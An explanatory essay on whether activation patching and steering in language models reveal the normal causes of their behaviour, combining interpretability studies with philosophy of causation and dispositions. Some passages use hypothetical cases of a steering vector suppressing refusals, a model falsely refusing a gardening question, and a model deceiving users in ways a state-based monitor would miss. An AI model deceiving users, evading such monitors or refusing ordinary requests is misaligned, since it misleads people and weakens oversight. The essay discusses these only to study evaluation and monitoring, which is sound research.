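# Whether recreating a model's internal states reproduces the normal causes of its behaviour

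## How researchers copy and shift a model's internal states

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Two standard techniques change those numbers while the network is running. In activation patching, a researcher copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed vector to that state. When the behaviour then changes as expected, researchers who study language models often conclude that the copied or shifted state also produces the behaviour in ordinary use. This inference can fail. Philosophers have long worked on closely related problems about causes and interventions, and most of the theorems and experiments that bear on the inference in neural networks date from 2025 and 2026.

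### What an activation is

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token position separately. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling steps,

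h′ = h + a + m

Here h is the vector that enters the layer at some position, a is the output of the attention block, m is the output of the MLP block (which takes h + a as its input), and h′ is the vector that goes on to the next layer. The running sum is called the residual stream. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, treats it as a shared channel that the blocks read from and write to.

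An activation is any vector the network computes at a given layer and token position during a run. It may be the residual stream, the output of an MLP block, or the output of one attention head (each attention block has several heads working in parallel). A natural run is a run with no intervention. Since the weights are fixed, the input determines the activations in a natural run. A researcher who has the weights can record all of these activations, and can also stop the computation at any point, replace an activation with a different value, and let the rest continue.

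### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Suppose a researcher wants to know which part of the model processes the landmark. She picks a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in", which the model completes with "Paris". She runs the model on the Louvre prompt (the source run) and saves the activations. While running it on the Colosseum prompt (the destination run), she replaces one activation, such as the output of the MLP block in layer 10 at the landmark's last token, with the saved value from the same place. Every later step that depends on that activation now uses the Louvre value. She compares the output with that of the unpatched Colosseum run, then repeats the process for other layers to find where the copied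 activation moves the answer from Rome towards Paris.

The usual measure of that movement is the logit difference, the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other. *Projective Steering*, to shorten a long title, still uses it in November 2026 on models that take images as well as text: *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) always computes the difference towards the answer of the run that supplies the activation. In the landmark example this gives

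LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

To compare patches across prompts, Zhao divides the change by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (LD patched − LD destination) / (LD source − LD destination)

As a made-up example, suppose LD is −4 in the Colosseum run and +4 in the Louvre run. A patch that raises LD from −4 to +2 covers six of the eight units between them, so recovery is 0.75. Recovery can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, because the rest of the network may respond nonlinearly to the patch.

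Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probabilities for two reasons. Components that raise the logits of all city names equally do not affect it. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But they warn that the logit difference can give a false positive. If a patch just breaks the computation, so that Rome and Paris end up with equal logits, the logit difference in the example rises from −4 to 0. That counts as a recovery of 0.5, even though the patch has contributed nothing in favour of Paris. Looking at the two logits separately exposes the problem.

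A patch only traces the difference between the two prompts. If the researcher had taken her source activations from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", she would have located where the model represents the language. Everything the prompts share, such as the fact that a location should come next, stays in place in the destination run and helps to produce the answer. A copied activation also carries the results of earlier processing. An activation from layer 10 of the Louvre run already contains the results of the layers before it, so the patched run can output "Paris" even though none of its own earlier layers processed the word "Louvre".

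### Steering vectors

Steering does not need a saved state for each new prompt. The researcher builds one vector in advance and adds it wherever she wants the behaviour. In an early version, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), the vector is the difference between the activations on a single pair of prompts, one that expresses a property (love, say) and one that expresses its opposite. A single pair differs in many accidental ways. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) therefore averages over many pairs. Write xᵢ⁺ for the prompt in pair i that shows the wanted property, xᵢ⁻ for its partner, and h(x) for the activation at a fixed layer and position. With N pairs the steering vector is

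v = (1/N) Σ [h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)]

and the intervention replaces h by

h + αv

where the coefficient α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. The 2023 method adds the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, so that it acts throughout the model's reply.

The method has hardly changed since. For *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), researchers generated responses under an instruction such as "Respond like a strategic planner" and under an opposing one ("Do not plan or outline"), took the difference between the two sets' mean activations, and added the resulting vector at each step of generation. In one example, adding the vector for an "arbiter" persona partway through a chain of reasoning made the model settle on a solution and stop.

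Patching inserts a vector that the model has computed before, though in another context. Steering may create a vector, h + αv, that no natural run would produce, and this becomes more likely as α grows. Averaging also keeps every systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, including any the researcher didn't intend.

### Three claims that one experiment may seem to support

If the patch at layer 10 works and the model answers "Paris" to the Colosseum prompt, the researcher might make three different claims. The control claim is that she can control the answer by changing this activation. The sufficiency claim is that putting the Louvre activation in place produces "Paris" even when the prompt would otherwise have led to another answer. The normal-cause claim is that in natural runs, where nobody intervenes, the model answers "Paris" to "The Louvre is in" because of this activation.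 Only the normal-cause claim describes the model's normal mechanism, the computation that produces the behaviour in natural runs.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the most systematic case for keeping such claims apart in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They ask researchers to state the exact quantity that would answer their question, then check whether the evidence is enough to determine it. They sort questions using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests. If a simple classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, this shows only that refusal is decodable at that layer. If overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses, this shows that intervening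 there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will survive new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). A counterfactual question is about a single case, such as which change in the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it complied with.

Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. Even evidence from the right rung can fail to establish a claim, because several different internal explanations can fit all of a study's results. Joshi and colleagues call this an identification gap. It occurs even for the control claim, which looks the safest of the three.

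To claim that an intervention controls a model's behaviour, researchers need evidence of what it controls. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected", and tested them on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With the original lettering, steering raised the margin of the target answer over its rival by 4.63 (in units of log-likelihood, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same size). They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The margin of the old target letter over its rival still rose by 3.00, but the margin of the intended meaning over its rival fell by 0.33. Much of what had looked like control over a moral judgement was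 control over which letter the model printed. On Social Chemistry 101, another dataset of everyday moral judgements, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter. A gain on the original test alone could not have distinguished these two cases.

The evidence needed to show sufficiency depends on what the researcher means by the word. Joshi and colleagues take patching to identify a set of components whose replacement is sufficient to shift the model's outputs on average, which is hardly more than control. On the stronger reading, the state produces the behaviour, so the patched run must give the answer itself, with a recovery near 1 and "Paris" as the top-ranked output. Even then, the state is sufficient only given the destination run, which still supplies an English sentence asking for a place.

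Sufficiency in the stronger reading also doesn't show how the model normally reaches its answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They first looked for the earliest layer after which the representation of "Angela Merkel" needs no more processing. To do this, they copied a layer's output into all later layers at the same position and checked whether the model still answered "German". They then searched the layers up to that point for a minimal set that was enough to produce the answer. In each trial, only the candidate layers processed Merkel's representation, each receiving the output of the previous candidate, while the skipped layers received activations from a run about Bill Gates. For most facts, a handful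 of layers, not all adjacent, was enough. When the search also included layers beyond the early stopping point, it found at least one other set that gave the right answer for most facts.

The alternative sets are longer and lie deeper in the network than the primary paths, which Hochman and colleagues say the model uses in natural runs. If they are right, a researcher who found an alternative set first would have patched the model successfully and got the correct answer, but misunderstood how the model normally recalls the fact. The label "primary" also calls for some caution, because it too rests on patched runs. The early availability of the fact does not quite prove that the model reads it from there without patching.

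Neither patching nor steering provides direct evidence for the normal-cause claim. Zhao notes that a steering vector may have "bypassed the normal upstream computation" that would have created the state. Patching has the same problem, because it inserts an activation that has already been computed. In their case study of steering, Joshi and colleagues similarly conclude that if the output varies with α, then v can be used to change the behaviour. Showing that the model has an internal variable for honesty or refusal, and computes with it, requires further evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of input and sensible interaction with the rest of the computation.

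They also argue that patching does not even answer counterfactual questions about a single run. For example, if a model has just completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", we might ask what it would have said if its layer-5 activation had been the one from the Colosseum prompt. In Pearl's scheme, we would answer this by inferring the background factors behind the observed run, changing the variable, and computing the result with those factors held fixed. They argue that patching performs only the second of these steps.

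This seems too strict for a transformer. The input and the weights determine every activation, so there are no hidden background factors to infer, and the patched run computes what the network would have done with that one vector replaced. (This is less clear for a more abstract variable, such as "which city the landmark is in", because one must then say which activations count as changing it and which stay fixed.) Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching matches a true counterfactual. But even an exact counterfactual describes an altered run, so it doesn't establish what normally causes the behaviour. Even a test of necessity, which removes the state and checks whether the behaviour disappears, can mislead, because another part of the network may take over and hide the contribution of the part that normally produces the behaviour.

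Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the wording of each with the rung its method can reach. About half (53.5%) allowed a stronger reading than the method supports, or 47% after they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". Typically, a paper described a patching result as if it had found the one mechanism the model uses. These figures are rough because language models did the rating, and rates ranged from 34% to 66% across the seven that applied the same codebook. The codebook also counts "encodes" as a claim on the top rung, while the checklist in the same paper lists it as an example of mere association. The study measured only wording, so a paper got no credit for qualifying its claim in a later section. Still, the study suggests that readers will regularly see results described as normal causes when the evidence shows only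 control or sufficiency.

Some of those claims about normal causes may still be true. A state copied from a natural run could well do the same thing in the patched run as in its original run, and a steering vector could act through a process the model also uses without steering. The question is when a successful patch or steer justifies such a claim, and what else a researcher would have to know about the inserted state and its path to the output before making it.

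## What "the normal cause" of a behaviour can mean

Researchers who read a successful patch as evidence of a normal cause rely on an argument that they seldom write out. Let S be a state of the network, such as the activation at the landmark's last token in layer 10, and let B be a behaviour, such as answering "Paris". The argument then runs:

1. In natural runs, S produces B.
2. The intervention puts the model in S.
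3. What follows from S does not depend on how S arose.
4. So B, when it follows the intervention, has its normal cause.

Premise 1 is false if S merely accompanies B. The prompt might produce S in one part of the network and cause B through another. Premise 2 is false if the inserted vector matches S only in the respect the researcher had in mind, which is always a risk with steering. Premise 3 is false if later layers combine S with something that differs between the two runs. In the landmark example, the tokens "is in" come after the landmark, and their activations already contain information about the Colosseum before layer 10.

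In practice, researchers often reverse the argument and infer premise 1 from seeing B after the intervention. But the experiment would give the same result even if S could produce B and hardly ever occurred in natural runs, or if S did occur in them while something else produced B.

A transformer guarantees premise 3 in one case, when the researcher replaces the residual stream at every token position in a layer with its values from the source run. The next-token scores then depend only on those values, so the rest of that computation is identical to the source run. The guarantee no longer holds when the model generates further tokens, because the earlier layers process each new token by attending to unpatched activations from the destination prompt. Patching a single activation does not guarantee premise 3 even for the first token.

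### What an intervention does to earlier causes

The philosopher James Woodward gave a much-used definition of an intervention in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Suppose we want to know whether X causes Y. On his definition, which Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, quote in full, I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if and only if:

- I causes X;
- for some values of I, X stops depending on its other causes and depends on I alone;
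- every causal path from I to Y goes through X;
- I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts along a path that does not go through X.

An intervention on X occurs when I takes a value that fixes the value of X. In a patching experiment, X is the activation, Y is the output, and I is the researcher's decision to overwrite X, which causes X to change.

Baumgartner and Drouet illustrate the condition about paths with a drug trial. A researcher treats depressed patients with an antidepressant to learn whether depression causes their insomnia. If the drug also makes people sleepy, the trial tells her nothing about depression. Code that overwrites one activation has no such side effect, so the condition holds as long as X is the activation itself. It can fail when X is the concept she takes the activation to carry. The steering vectors that Gao and colleagues built to change a moral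 judgement also changed which letter the model favoured, and so reached the output by a second path. (Whether anyone can intervene in this sense on a variable that depends on lower-level ones is a further dispute, which Woodward took up in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011).)

In a medical trial, assigning treatment by coin toss meets the independence condition. A patching study meets it more easily, by running the same destination prompt with and without the patch. A study that steered only the prompts on which the model already leaned towards B would violate it.

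The remaining condition, that X stops depending on its other causes, cuts the link to the past. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, Pearl's version of the idea appears as "lifting" a variable "from the influence of the old functional mechanism": one deletes the equation that used to determine the variable, writes in a fixed value, and leaves every other equation alone. For a network with prompt P, the equations are

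S = f(P)

B = g(S, P)

Here f is the computation that leads up to S, and g is everything after it. P appears in g because some information from the prompt reaches the output without passing through S. A patch replaces the first equation with S = s*, where s* comes from the source run, so the output becomes g(s*, P). Since f no longer determines S in the destination run, even many successful patches are evidence only about g, and don't show how the model gets from the prompt to S.

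The cut lets researchers test whether two things are correlated only because they share a cause. Suppose X and Y are both effects of Z and neither affects the other. They will be correlated, so observing X helps to predict Y. But if someone sets X, the correlation disappears, because X no longer depends on Z. Setting S can therefore exclude the possibility that the prompt produces S and B separately, but it also removes the process that normally produces S from the experiment.

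Steering adds a new cause to an activation without removing the old ones, because the h in h + αv still depends on the prompt. Baumgartner and Drouet call an intervention "soft" if it meets every condition except the one about cutting old links, and they report that researchers can still learn a good deal about causal structure from soft interventions. But because the steered activation depends on both the prompt and the vector, it is harder to say what the behaviour after steering is evidence of.

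Baumgartner and Drouet also raise a difficulty for the definition itself. To establish that I causes X, an interventionist must intervene on I, which requires a further intervention, and so on. They conclude that anyone who identifies an intervention must draw on causal knowledge from elsewhere. This seems harmless for raw activations, since the researcher can see from the code which numbers feed into which. It is more serious for a variable such as "the landmark the model has in mind", which the code does not define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* includes an objection from the philosopher Alexander Reutlinger, who thinks that one could drop Woodward's conditions and simply imagine X set to a value. Overwriting an activation comes very close to this, but the conditions are still worth checking whenever the claim is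 about what the activation stands for.

A patch that meets these conditions establishes a cause in Woodward's sense. He counts X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. This is a weak requirement, because an activation would pass even if the only values that changed the output were ones it never takes in a natural run. Calling the activation a *normal* cause adds the claim that it makes this difference at the values, and against the background, found in natural runs.

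### Near causes and distant causes

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on mechanistic explanation distinguishes two uses of the question "why?": to ask how something came about, and to ask how a system's parts produce what it does. For a network, the first use covers both the history of the run, which leads from the prompt to S, and the history of training, which explains why the weights turn such prompts into S at all. Patching replaces the history of the run but leaves the training history unchanged.

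"Normal cause" can therefore mean either the near cause, which is the state the rest of the computation acts on, or the whole route from the prompt. The conclusion follows from the three premises only if it means the near cause, because the patched run reached S through a script that copied some numbers, not by the normal route. The claim that "the model answers by looking up the landmark's city in the early layers" is about the route, so successful patches at layer 10 cannot establish it by themselves.

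Restricting the claim to near causes does not remove every difficulty. In *Freedom to Act* (1973), the philosopher Donald Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The desire and belief that would explain a deliberate release cause this one too, yet he did not let go on purpose. Philosophers call such cases deviant causal chains. The obvious fix is to require that the desire and belief cause the movement "in the right way", but Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

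Christopher Peacocke makes one well-known attempt in *Holistic Explanation* (1979). He requires, roughly, that the cause explain the details of the effect, so that a somewhat different intention would have led to a correspondingly different movement. The climber's case fails this test because almost any sufficiently alarming thought would have loosened his hand in the same way.

The test carries over to networks quite well. Suppose a vector meant to represent "this request is dangerous" makes a model decline a question about gardening. The later layers may be treating the question as they treat dangerous ones, or the vector may be so large that it garbles the computation and the model gives a stock apology. The number of refusals could be the same in both cases. A researcher could tell them apart by varying the inserted state. If the later layers are treating the question as dangerous, a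 vector for danger from poison should produce a refusal that mentions poison, and a vector for a minor danger should produce a warning and then an answer. If every large vector produces the same apology, the case is like that of the unnerved climber. In a transformer, this kind of deviance must come from a difference in the inserted vector or in the activations around it, since identical complete states have identical effects.

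Another of Davidson's cases concerns the history before the state. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), he imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroying his body as he stands nearby and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and writes philosophy papers, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson held that Swampman does not recognise the friends, because he has never met them. He also doubted that Swampman means anything by the sounds he makes, because meaning depends on past dealings with the things one's words are about.

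The counterpart in a network would be a randomly generated vector that happened to equal the Louvre activation exactly. Later layers receive only numbers, so the effects would be the same. Swampman is therefore no objection to an inference about what S goes on to do, though he is an objection to some descriptions of the result. Verbs such as "recognise" and "recall" imply a history, and a model that outputs "Paris" after a patch has not recalled where the landmark in its prompt is, since that landmark is in Rome.

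Philosophers have not settled whether history also fixes what an activation represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, list training examples as one candidate, along with current inputs, effects on behaviour and relations to other vectors. Describing a patching experiment seems to require part of an answer. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, adopt three criteria for when an activation represents a feature: it carries information about the feature, it influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it can get the feature wrong. In the patched run the model treats the Colosseum as the Louvre, which looks like a clear error of this kind. But that description makes sense only if the activation keeps its content when moved. Anyone who thinks content depends on what caused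 the state in the present run would have to describe the experiment differently.

### Dispositions and their causal bases

Claims about models are often about what the models tend to do. Philosophers call such tendencies dispositions, and their standard example is fragility. On the simplest analysis, which many philosophers reject because of counterexamples, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if s occurred. If this analysis were right, one could find out whether a model has a disposition by producing the stimulus and watching what the model does.

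In some cases, an object has a disposition that does not show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits Mark Johnston with the example of a fragile glass wrapped in packing material. The glass would not break if struck, but it seems as fragile as ever, and the packing only *masks* its fragility. In other cases, the response occurs without the disposition. Johnston's *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992) describes a gold chalice that an angel finds so garish that he has resolved to shatter it if anyone drops it. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) gives a similar example, in which a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam hears it and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it only *mimics* fragility.

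The chalice lacks a suitable causal basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three Theses about Dispositions*, argue that every disposition has one. A causal basis is the property, or set of properties, that together with the stimulus is causally sufficient for the response, or for a certain chance of it if the disposition is probabilistic. For the glass, it is some feature of how its molecules bond. They also argue that a disposition is distinct from its basis, since being fragile is just having *some* basis or other for breaking when struck, and a teacup and a light bulb may have different ones. Their third thesis is that the disposition itself does not cause the response. Lewis resists this thesis. But if it is right, "the model refused because it has a propensity to refuse" does not name a cause, and anyone who wants to find the normal cause must look for the basis.

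Lewis gives a better analysis that includes the causal basis. A thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if it has an intrinsic property that would, together with s, cause r if the thing kept that property for long enough after s occurred. He adds that nothing else about the thing itself should be needed. "Intrinsic" excludes properties that consist in relations to other things. His example is Willie, a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother. People who bother Willie come to harm, but the disposition responsible is his brother's.

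In a language model the stimulus is the prompt. The basis must exist before the prompt arrives, so it consists of the weights and the way the network connects them. An activation is a stage in the process that the prompt sets off, like the tiny cracks that spread through a glass after a blow, so it isn't part of the basis. A researcher who patches in S therefore resembles someone who cuts cracks into an object by hand and then watches it fall apart. She learns that objects with such cracks fall apart, but she could get the same result with a steel plate that no ordinary blow would crack.

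### What a steered model is disposed to do

Two recent accounts apply this vocabulary to AI. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat capabilities and propensities as dispositions. A capability shows in how success varies with the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum. A propensity shows in how behaviour varies with incentives, for example whether the prompt presents a harmful act as justified or hints that nobody is watching. In both cases the quantity to measure is

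p(v | π, θ)

where v is the behaviour, π the relevant features of the context, and θ the properties of the system. The evaluator keeps the system fixed and varies π. Steering does the opposite, keeping the prompt fixed and changing what happens inside. The rate of some behaviour under steering is therefore not a point on the original model's curve, unless a change of context would have had the same internal effect.

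Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They define the model as the function from input tokens to output scores, fixed by architecture and parameters. They treat the rest of the system, including the tokenizer, the sampling procedure and any hidden instructions, as background conditions. A steering vector acts inside the function. Adding the same vector at every position of a layer is arithmetically the same as giving that layer an extra bias term, which is a parameter. The steered system is therefore a different model by their definition, and inferring the original model's dispositions from those of the steered model requires an argument.

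The first model may have had the disposition all along. A model that has learned to decline certain questions may still have everything it needs to answer them. A vector that suppresses the refusal would then remove what was masking the disposition, as unpacking the glass removes what kept it from breaking. The best evidence for this would be an ordinary prompt that produces the same behaviour in the unsteered model through the same internal states. Voudouris and colleagues point out that for dangerous behaviours there may be no prompt that evaluators can ethically use, and these are also the cases where evaluators are most tempted to rely on steering.

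The disposition may instead be new. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a dead electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow on contact, even though the wire on its own is dead. A vector would be like this device if it supplied a step that the weights could never have produced from any prompt. Or the vector may yield only the outward response, like the favoured letters in Gao and colleagues' experiment. As in the styrofoam case, the model would then produce the output of a moral judgement without making one.

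Lewis describes a harder case, in which a glass is fragile because of one property. A blow would at once remove that property and give the glass another that also makes it fragile. The glass breaks when struck, but its breaking does not manifest the fragility it had beforehand. Similarly, a model might refuse harmful requests both with and without steering, but through different computations, for instance because the steering vector activates a pathway that is inactive in natural runs. Seeing refusals in both conditions would therefore not be enough to show that steering had revealed the normal mechanism.

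How much this matters depends on the behaviour. Lewis observes that "fragile" seems to require that a thing break by a certain "direct and standard process", which the styrofoam dish does not undergo. "Lethal virus" has no such requirement. HIV is called lethal even though it mostly kills by disabling the body's defences against other infections. Some descriptions of AI systems don't require a particular process either. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon, it hardly matters how it arrived at them. "Honest" seems closer to "fragile", because most people would not call a model honest if a vector made it utter true sentences whatever its own computation indicated. Harding and Sharadin allow for both kinds of description, since their criteria for success may apply to a model's internal states as well as to its output.

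Some philosophers reject the idea of mimicry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dispositions, Sungho Choi maintains that a styrofoam dish within earshot of the man who hates it really is disposed to break when struck, and lacks only the disposition to break when struck in his absence. One could similarly say that a model is disposed to do B while the vector is on. The choice between these views matters little here, because both sides can agree that it leaves open what a claim about normal causes is about: whether the model would do B with the vector off, on which prompts, and by what process.

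### Whether the near cause is enough

An engineer may reply that she needs none of this to predict and change what the model does. She only needs to know that B follows when S is in place. Her reply has support. Voudouris and colleagues argue that one can measure a disposition without knowing the mechanism behind it, just as one can find the force at which a glass breaks without a theory of glass. They require only evidence that a causal relationship exists. Williams and colleagues hold that a network has no single correct breakdown into parts, and that the level of mechanism that matters depends on whether the aim is to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception.

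The reply seems right for steering as a tool. If adding a vector makes a model more concise in every setting where people use it, nobody needs to know whether the model is normally concise for the same reason. The reply is weaker outside the tested settings. Engineers can estimate a material's strength from moderate loads because they expect it to fail in the same way under heavier ones. Extrapolating from steered runs requires a similar expectation, and if the vector has replaced the behaviour's normal cause with a different one, those runs are a poor guide to the unsteered model.

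The engineer also considers too narrow a range of predictions. The Open Encyclopedia's entry on mechanistic explanation gives the example of a flagpole, whose height one can calculate from its shadow and the angle of the sun, although neither explains why the pole is that tall. The shadow is a good basis for prediction as long as nobody interferes with it. An implanted state, by contrast, supports predictions about runs in which someone has interfered, while safety researchers often need predictions about runs in which nobody has. Suppose that adding S makes a model deceive its users 95% of the time, but S is present in only a third of the natural runs in which the model deceives them. Adding S would be an excellent way to produce deception for a test. However, a monitor that detects S would miss two thirds of the natural cases, and deleting S from every run would not change those cases.

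## Micro-level and macro-level causes

Whether an intervention puts a model in the same state as a natural run depends partly on how detailed the description of the state is. Suppose a model is adding up a list of numbers, and a researcher changes an activation so that, as she interprets the network, the running total goes from 9 to 12, and the model's later answers change to match. The neuron values in her altered activation may differ from those in every activation the model computes when the total really is 12, and match them only in what they represent. In that case, she has not recreated the normal cause of the answer if that cause is the exact set of neuron values, but she may have if the cause is that the total is 12.

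### Supervenience and multiple realisation

The value of one neuron is a micro-level variable, while "the running total" is a macro-level variable because many configurations of neurons can give it the same value. The talk *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* presents all interpretability research as an attempt to combine micro-level variables into macro-level ones that describe the network simply but faithfully.

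Philosophers use two terms for the relation between the levels. A property supervenes on lower-level properties if it cannot change unless they change too. It is multiply realisable if different lower-level states, called its realisers, can each give rise to it. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, treat a supervening property as a function of its base, which covers both ideas. If x is the vector of neuron values and M is the macro-level variable, then

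M = m(x)

The same x always gives the same M, which is supervenience. Several different x may give the same M, which is multiple realisation.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, take an example from neuroscience. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a brain region that encodes monkeys' plans to reach for a target. A program used these recordings to predict, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Average firing rates encode the intention, and very different sequences of firing can have the same average, so a monkey can have the same intention on two occasions while its neurons fire differently. This raises the question of whether a monkey's reach for a piece of fruit is caused by its intention or by the particular pattern of firing that realised the intention that time.

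### The exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that the micro-level state leaves the macro-level state nothing to cause. His target was the view that beliefs and intentions are distinct from brain states, supervene on them, and still cause behaviour. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls his argument the leading objection to that view. In the simplified form that List and Menzies give, with M for the macro-level property, P for the micro-level property that realises it on some occasion, and B for the behaviour, it runs:

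1. M is distinct from P, since other micro-level properties could realise it.
2. M supervenes on P.
3. P is causally sufficient for B.
4. If a property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
5. So M does not cause B.

Premise 3 rests on the assumption that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause when the argument is about brains, but anyone can check the premise for a neural network by reading the code. The weights and all the activations at one layer determine the activations at the next, and no step of the arithmetic has a term for a running total. Someone who accepts the argument should therefore say that the total never causes the model's answer, however closely the two vary together.

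Critics attack premise 4, the exclusion principle. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo shows its appeal with a scene from a Ray Bradbury novel in which twelve-year-old Douglas orders his town to wake up. The clock booms and the sun rises, but not because of him, since other factors had already guaranteed both. Under the principle, an intention likewise doesn't cause a movement, because the neurons had already guaranteed that movement.

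Yablo replies that an intention is much more closely related to its neural realiser than Douglas is to the clock. If someone trains a pigeon to peck at patches that are both red and round, being red and round is enough for a patch to cause a peck. The patch's redness is still relevant, because being red is part of being red and round. Yablo thinks mental states are, in a similar sense, parts of the physical states that realise them, so a physical state can be sufficient for an action without making the mental state causally irrelevant.

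### Proportionality and difference-making

Yablo also argues that the macro-level property is often the better candidate for the cause. In his best-known example, a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red targets of any shade, pecks at a scarlet one. "It was red" seems to describe the cause better than "it was scarlet", because she would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo says that one candidate cause *screens off* another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Red therefore screens off scarlet, but "coloured" does not screen off red, since Sophie would have ignored a green target. A cause is proportional to its effect if nothing less would have produced the effect and nothing more was needed.

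The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes two claims Yablo makes about Sophie. The weaker is that it is better to cite red than scarlet as the cause of her pecking, and the stronger is that "the scarlet colour caused her to peck" is false. The weaker claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to block the conclusion that macro-level properties are never causes.

List and Menzies build the same idea into a definition. The presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if and only if

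- in every relevantly similar situation with F, G is present;
- in every relevantly similar situation without F, G is absent.

They give the example of a drug that cures patients at any regular dose of 150 mg or more. "A dose above 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg does not work. "A dose of exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg also works. "A dose of at least 150 mg" meets both. The monkey's intention also meets both conditions. The particular firing pattern fails the second, because without it another pattern would have realised the same intention and the monkey would still have reached. So if causes are difference-makers, premise 4 is false, because the pattern is sufficient for the reach but the cause is the intention, which supervenes on the pattern.

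They then ask whether both levels can be difference-making causes of one effect, and prove that the answer depends on the system. Suppose M is a difference-making cause of B, and N is the state that realises M. If B would still occur under some small change in how the system realises M, they call the relation realisation-insensitive, and M is a cause but N is not. If B would disappear under every such change, the relation is realisation-sensitive and both are causes. In other systems, only N is a cause. For example, a pigeon trained to peck only at crimson responds to the specific shade, and "red" fails the first condition because she ignores scarlet. Which case applies to a given network is an empirical question that no general argument about levels can settle.

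Kim would answer that a cause, in his sense, produces its effect, which is more than a pattern of dependence. List and Menzies find this notion unclear. If production only means that the cause reliably guarantees the effect, then a man's taking a contraceptive pill produces his not becoming pregnant. Their objection seems a little quick when applied to networks, where production has a fairly clear sense because the numbers in one layer go into the multiplications and additions that yield the next. It is coherent to reserve the word "cause" for this kind of production, which places all the causes at the micro-level. But doing so doesn't address the question a researcher usually has, which is what would have had to be different for the model to answer differently.

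### What each view requires of a patch

On the macro-level view, a patch does not need to match a natural activation exactly. If the answer depends on the property "the landmark is in Paris", then an activation from a prompt about Notre-Dame recreates the cause as well as one from a prompt about the Louvre. A steered activation that matches neither would also recreate it, provided it realises the same property. To object, a critic would need to show that the steered activation's unusual neuron values affect the model's later computation, not just that they are unusual.

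On the micro-level view, a steered activation that represents the right concept but has different numerical values from the normal activation is a different cause with a similar effect. Patching comes closer to reproducing the normal cause because it copies the values exactly, though only at the places the researcher patches.

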